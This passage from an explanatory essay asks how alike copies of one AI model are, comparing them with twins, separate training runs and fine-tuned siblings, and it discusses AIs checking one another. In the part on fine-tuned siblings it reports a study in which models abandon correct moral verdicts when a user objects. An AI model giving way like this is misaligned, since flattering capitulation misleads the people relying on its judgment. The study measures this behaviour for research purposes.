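3. They rebuilt 20 ordinary agents outside the society. Each kept its own persona but received the donor's notes in place of its own.
4. They also made the opposite combination, the donor's persona with each ordinary agent's notes.
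5. They gave all the rebuilt agents 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour, and calculated how far each agent was from the average ordinary one. They repeated this with notes saved at different times and averaged the results.

On a scale where 1 is the donor's most extreme result, ordinary agents scored 0.19 on average and the donor 0.90. Agents given the donor's notes scored 0.60, and those given its persona scored 0.57. The notes moved agents 59 per cent of the way from ordinary to the donor, and the persona moved them 53 per cent, both of which the paper rounds to about 60 per cent. The scale measures how unusual an agent became, not in which direction, but the altered agents also fell between the ordinary ones and the donor in a plot of the two main dimensions.

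The donor and all the recipients ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, so they were exact copies in the sense used here. All twenty pairs shared one donor with an extreme persona, and a milder donor might have had less effect. Memory and persona are also not fully separate, because an authoritarian agent writes authoritarian notes, and a copy that reads them may take them as instructions about how to behave.

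The team then swapped notes and conversation history between agents in a running society. An ordinary agent that received the history of an agent that had by then stopped using the networks took no actions on them for 24 hours, compared with 49 when it kept its own history. When two active agents exchanged histories, one sent 1,148 direct messages instead of the 53 it would otherwise have sent, and 37 per cent of the 1,148 went to the other agent's former partners.

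These tests measured manner, opinions, and choices about what to do and whom to contact. They did not count wrong answers, so they do not show whether the altered agents also made different mistakes.

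## Where the two analogies fail

Identical twins share their genes from conception, before either has learned anything. Copies of a model share everything that training put into the weights, including facts, skills and bad habits, so they are more like two duplicates of one educated adult than like newborn twins.

### A recipe and a finished mind

The human genome is far too small to list the contents of a mind. *Lost in translation* puts its capacity at about 6 billion bits, roughly what fits on a compact disc. Counting one bit for each connection between neurons gives a low estimate for the brain of 100 trillion bits, about 17,000 times as much. The comparison is crude because a short set of rules can produce a very large pattern. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that the genome contains such rules, and that they give animals much of their behaviour without learning.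 A spider can build a web soon after birth, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Twins therefore start with a good deal in common, but chance and experience settle most of the details separately in each.

A model's weights leave no such details open, so copies start out much more alike than twins do. Identical twins are more like two training runs that share a recipe (the model's design, training text and training procedure) but use different random seeds. The recipe corresponds to the genome, and the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text, corresponds to the accidents of development.

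Scientists trained alike correspond more closely to two models fine-tuned from one base model than to two copies of one AI. A base model has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but has had no training to act as an assistant. The two models share most of their training and diverge during fine-tuning.

### Two runs from one recipe

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, all on the same collection of text. Runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy, and only two of the fifty stood out as unusual. But they agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If a question has four options and the answers are spread evenly among them, 0.5 means that two runs choose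 the same option about 63 per cent of the time. Two exact copies that each picked their most likely option would always match.

These models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million weights, and weak models guess a lot, which lowers agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, 2025) followed five of the runs at each size through training. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then moved sharply apart as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had begun. All of them got better at predicting text throughout, so two models can both improve while growing less alike. The runs differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

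Separate runs of even a very large model may still differ. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that disagreement between models shrinks slowly as they grow. They measured it by how much averaging several models' predictions improves on a typical member of the group. Making the models ten times larger reduced this gain by 17 to 37 per cent, depending on the model family. The errors that averaging could not remove shrank faster, so averaging removed a growing share of the avoidable error. Even so, in most of their comparisons, one larger model predicted better than a group of smaller ones with the same total number of weights.

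### Separately trained AI scientists

Two runs might differ in their details and still reach the same theory of the world. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* with small neural networks that learned physics from simulated motion.

Each network received the position and velocity of a moving object, such as a pendulum, and had to predict its acceleration. It first learned one function, *S*, of position and velocity. It then computed 172 terms from the derivatives of *S* and learned how much weight to give each. A network trained on several systems could learn a different *S* for each one, but had to use the same weights on the terms for all of them. It therefore needed one general method for calculating acceleration from *S*.

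Physicists have two standard methods of this kind. The Hamiltonian method uses an object's total energy, T + V, where T is the energy of its motion and V is the energy stored in its position. The Lagrangian method usually starts from the difference, T − V. To classify what a network had learned, the team found the numbers *a* and *b* that made aT + bV fit *S* best. They counted the theory as Hamiltonian if *a* and *b* had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs differed.

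Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists agree. Their networks, trained from different seeds, ended up with very different weights but much more similar theories. On a simple spring or pendulum, more than 90 per cent learned a Hamiltonian theory. On harder systems, most switched to a Lagrangian one.

However, the experiment gave the networks limited room to disagree. The researchers built them around a single function, supplied the list of terms, and described the motion in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian method, whereas the Hamiltonian method needs momentum. Human physicists working under the same restrictions might well agree too. Sorting theories by the signs of two numbers also puts some quite different functions in the same group.

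The networks' failures were less uniform. When the team introduced four systems one after another, one network failed at the pendulum, another at gravity and a third at a spring moving near the speed of light. One separately trained network can therefore succeed where another fails, though three examples are too few to show how often such networks fail together. Exact copies of the network that failed at gravity would all have failed at it too.

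The repaired twin analogy is useful mainly to a company that can afford to train its model more than once, rather than to one that trains a single model and copies it.

### Two models from one base

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than a second full training run, so it matters how much two models fine-tuned from the same base can differ. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the influence of the base from that of later training. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases of the kind psychologists study in people, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

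Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, but neither grouping separated the models well. On a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by base scored 0.10, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Models with the same base could therefore still differ considerably in their biases.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found much larger differences when they looked at individual questions. They showed models 240 short moral stories. In one, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, had a user object to it, and measured how much the objection changed the model's next verdict. They then tried to predict on which stories a released model would give in to the objection.

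For one model, Tülu-3 8B, once its relatives' answers without pressure were taken into account, using its own previous version as a predictor removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while using a sibling from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Models can therefore give way equally often but on different stories. A company that tested only one sibling would miss many of the other's weak points.

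The two studies are compatible. Itzhak and colleagues asked whether the base model or the fine-tuning data has more influence, and the base model can have more influence even when models built from it differ a great deal. Huang and Cai's models had also gone through more kinds of training after the base stage. A group of models that skipped the usual first stage of fine-tuning and learned only by trial and error inherited much more of the base model's pattern.

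Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments make it possible to put training runs, relatives and copies on one scale. They trained small models together up to a certain point, then let them continue separately on the same remaining text in different orders. The later the split, the less the models disagreed. The share of disagreement lost was roughly

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

The table uses this formula to show how much disagreement was left, compared with runs that were separate from the start.

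| What two models share | Disagreement left |
|---|---|
| Only the recipe | 100% |
| The first eighth of training | 66% |
| The first half | 37% |
| The first five eighths | 30% |
| The first nine tenths | 18% |
| The first five eighths, followed by light fine-tuning | 8–15% |
| All of it (exact copies) | 0% |

The light fine-tuning trained a small set of additional weights and left the original ones fixed. The figure for nine tenths is outside the range the team tested and is probably too high, because the formula still leaves 14 per cent when the models share all their training. The figure for copies is zero because their weights are identical.

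Scientists who leave the same laboratory read different papers afterwards, whereas these models all finished the same text. Models fine-tuned on different material might therefore disagree more than the table suggests. But the general pattern helps explain why the two judges that Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned from one base, changing only the seed, added so little to each other.

The lineage analogy explains fairly well where likeness between models comes from, but it is not a good way to estimate their shared mistakes. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that gives similarity scores of 0.35 for models trained on identical data, 0.28 for models from the same lineage and 0.17 for unrelated models. Shared errors follow lineage less closely. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models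 of different sizes. A company would therefore have to measure shared errors directly.

### A briefing instead of a childhood

A person takes about twenty years to grow up, and those years change the brain. A copy of an AI can read its context in minutes or less, without any change to its weights. This makes copies more alike than twins raised apart, because the context stops affecting a copy once the software removes it.

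A short text can still have a considerable effect while it is in the prompt. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned beliefs, such as that they were unlovable, from training on the reactions of people who held them. The beliefs carried over to other roles at 44 to 88 per cent of their original strength. Stating a belief in the prompt also worked, and the most effective prompts shifted the choices of all ten models by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points. But on tasks about competence, one model changed its behaviour only after fine-tuning.

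The analogy holds here if a context is compared to the briefing an adult receives before a job, and stored memories to the adult's diary. A briefing or a diary can change what a person does, as transplanted notes changed what copies did, but neither changes how the person was raised.

Chance also has more lasting effects on twins than on copies. An accident in the womb or in early childhood can affect a twin for life, whereas the random draws that choose a copy's words start afresh with every answer. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* reports no detectable tendency for one model to get particular questions wrong together when its answers were drawn independently. A copy's unlucky mistake on one question therefore does not help to predict which others it will get wrong. Sampling gives copies different answers but no lasting individual character, which again makes them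 more alike than twins.

The twin analogy becomes reasonable again once copies keep memories, for as long as those memories last. If a copy happens to try one method first and records that it worked, that chance event can influence everything it does afterwards.

Training text could, in principle, make two copies of a model differ more than any two twins. A twin learns from one life, whereas a model learns from the writing of millions of people and may be able to imitate many of them. But developers train the model to play one helpful assistant by default, and its copies all inherit that default, which has no equivalent in a twin's upbringing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) traces the assistant's character mainly to helpful, harmless kinds of people already present in the base model. When researchers pushed base models towards the assistant, the models wrote more like such people and mentioned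 religious or spiritual purposes less often. The twin analogy is no guide to how much of the original variety a prompt recovers, and only experiments can show that.

Training on much the same text may also make models from different companies alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably exaggerate how similarly the models think. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Human forecasters' errors on the same questions would be a useful comparison.

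Instructions given to copies of an AI can differ far more than the homes twins grow up in. Most separated twins grew up in a fairly narrow range of families, but a company can tell one copy to doubt everything and another to defend a theory no matter what. Copies could therefore differ more than twins do, if they follow their instructions. Xiao and colleagues had models introduce themselves several times as each persona, and calculated how much of the variation in their language came from the persona and how much from random sampling. The persona's share averaged about 51 per cent in the most consistent model and 17 per cent in the least consistent, where most of the variation was random.

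Researchers choose the range of instructions they give to copies of an AI, and no figure from twin research can allow for that choice. The human numbers therefore don't apply to copies, but the rule that differences depend on the range of surroundings is worth keeping.

### Retraining, shared memories and careers

A company can also change the weights, which is the basis of Trammell's hope for diverse AI teams. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) reports that when variants of one model continued training on different bodies of text, their personality scores moved apart, though not always in the direction that the style of the text suggested. Nobody can retrain an adult twin this way, so AI copies can differ more than the human case suggests. Once retrained, they no longer share the same weights and are better described as members of a lineage than as twins.

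Memories can make copies either more or less alike. Separated twins can tell each other about their lives, but neither can acquire the other's past. A company can merge the notes of a thousand copies every night and give all of them the result, or it can erase everything and start again. Merging makes the copies more alike and helps them coordinate, but it removes differences that might have exposed an error. Nobody can undo the fifty years of experience behind the differences between twins at fifty, whereas the company decides how long a difference between copies lasts, so twin studies cannot predict how much copies will differ. The analogy is useful only for copies whose memories stay separate.

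A different weakness of the lineage analogy is that scientists have reasons to break with their teachers. They need to show independence to get a job, and the largest rewards can go to those who leave their teachers' topics. A copy has no career and gains nothing by proving another copy wrong. Unless someone gives copies a reason to differ, they will probably differ less from one another than scientists from the same laboratory do.

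It is hard to give models a scientist's incentive to differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models with a penalty for agreeing with one another. The models disagreed more at every size, but they also became worse at prediction, and the two effects largely cancelled out. A scientist who disagrees with everyone gains little unless the new idea turns out to be good. A closer imitation of a scientific career would reward a model for being right where the others are wrong, which is possible only where someone can check the answer.

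### The missing population

Even a perfect experiment on one model could not produce a figure comparable to the twin correlations for IQ, because a twin correlation needs many pairs from a varied population. *The Genetic and Environmental Architecture of the Human Functional Connectome* (2026), for example, attributes 66 per cent of its participants' variation in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) to genes. Copies of one model are like a single pair of twins with nobody else to compare them to, since one model alone provides no variation between models.

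Other models can serve as the comparison, but the answer then depends on which ones are chosen. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for things to do with a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times on each of ten prompts. The model accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in how original the ideas were, the prompt for 36 per cent, particular combinations of model and prompt for 12 per cent, and random sampling for 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51 per cent, the prompt for 4 per cent, combinations of the two for 11 per cent, and random sampling for 34 per cent.

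These shares can be converted to the equivalent of twin correlations. Two copies with the same prompt differ only in sampling, so the correlation between their originality scores is 0.41 + 0.36 + 0.12, or 0.89. Copies with different prompts, which are more like twins raised apart, have only the model in common, so their correlation is 0.41. Removing the other eleven models removes the model's share from the total. The table shows the result if the remaining shares are typical of the one model left.

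| Two copies compared on | Among twelve models | Among copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, same prompt | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Originality, different prompts | 0.41 | 0 |
| Number of ideas, same prompt | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Number of ideas, different prompts | 0.51 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column come from comparing copies only with other copies of the same model, so they don't measure how alike the copies are. The correlation would be 0 even if all the copies produced nearly identical lists.

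Choosing a better population would help only partly. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) treats the models of seven providers as a sample from a wider population of possible models. That assumption is sensible for some calculations, but nobody can draw a random sample of possible models as researchers can draw twins from a national register. The available models come from a few companies and share much of their training text. If these models are all alike, copies of any one of them will have a low correlation because the population varies so little. Small samples add more uncertainty. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared six models, differences between models accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in one measure and 49 per cent in another.

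The twin correlation can't be used for copies of one model. The correlation between their errors can replace it, because it depends on variation between questions, not between minds. It can be calculated for two copies as long as the questions have known answers and are typical of the work the copies will do.

### What counts as one individual

All of these comparisons assume that each copy is an individual, as each twin is. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, questions this in *The Pando Problem*. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also a single organism.

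A person's body, memories, character and aims normally go together, so nobody has to ask which of them is the person. Kulveit argues that they can be separated in AI. The individual could be one conversation, all the conversations that use the same weights, a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates, or the character itself. The same weights can produce several characters, and with enough fine-tuning another model could probably take on a character fairly faithfully. Kulveit compares this to a tulku, a Tibetan Buddhist teacher whom others recognise in childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier teacher and raise accordingly.

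Whether the individual is the model or each copy matters for plans in which AIs check or compete with one another. If the individual is the model, asking a thousand copies to check a result is like asking one person to check it a thousand times. Kulveit illustrates the problem with competition by suggesting that you hold a toothpick in each hand and try to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other.

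This argument from intuition can't settle how often copies share mistakes. The copies that played a sceptic and an advocate in *More Debate, Same Evidence* erred together much more often than two independent judges would, but they were not equivalent to one judge consulted twice. Kulveit advises asking whether a conclusion still holds if the individual is defined differently. Forecasts that simply count copies as researchers fail this test, while a measured error correlation passes because it compares two sets of answers, however many individuals produced them.

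A copied human mind would suit the twin analogy better in several ways. Hanson's emulated workers would also begin as duplicates of a finished adult, so at first they would be far more alike than twins, but each one's experience would then change its own brain. Each would have learned from one human life, would remember people outside its clan, and might have ambitions that set it against its fellow copies. Researchers could also compare them with a varied population of other people and calculate something like a twin correlation. The analogy would weaken if their owners regularly restored them from old backups, because the copies would have little time to diverge.
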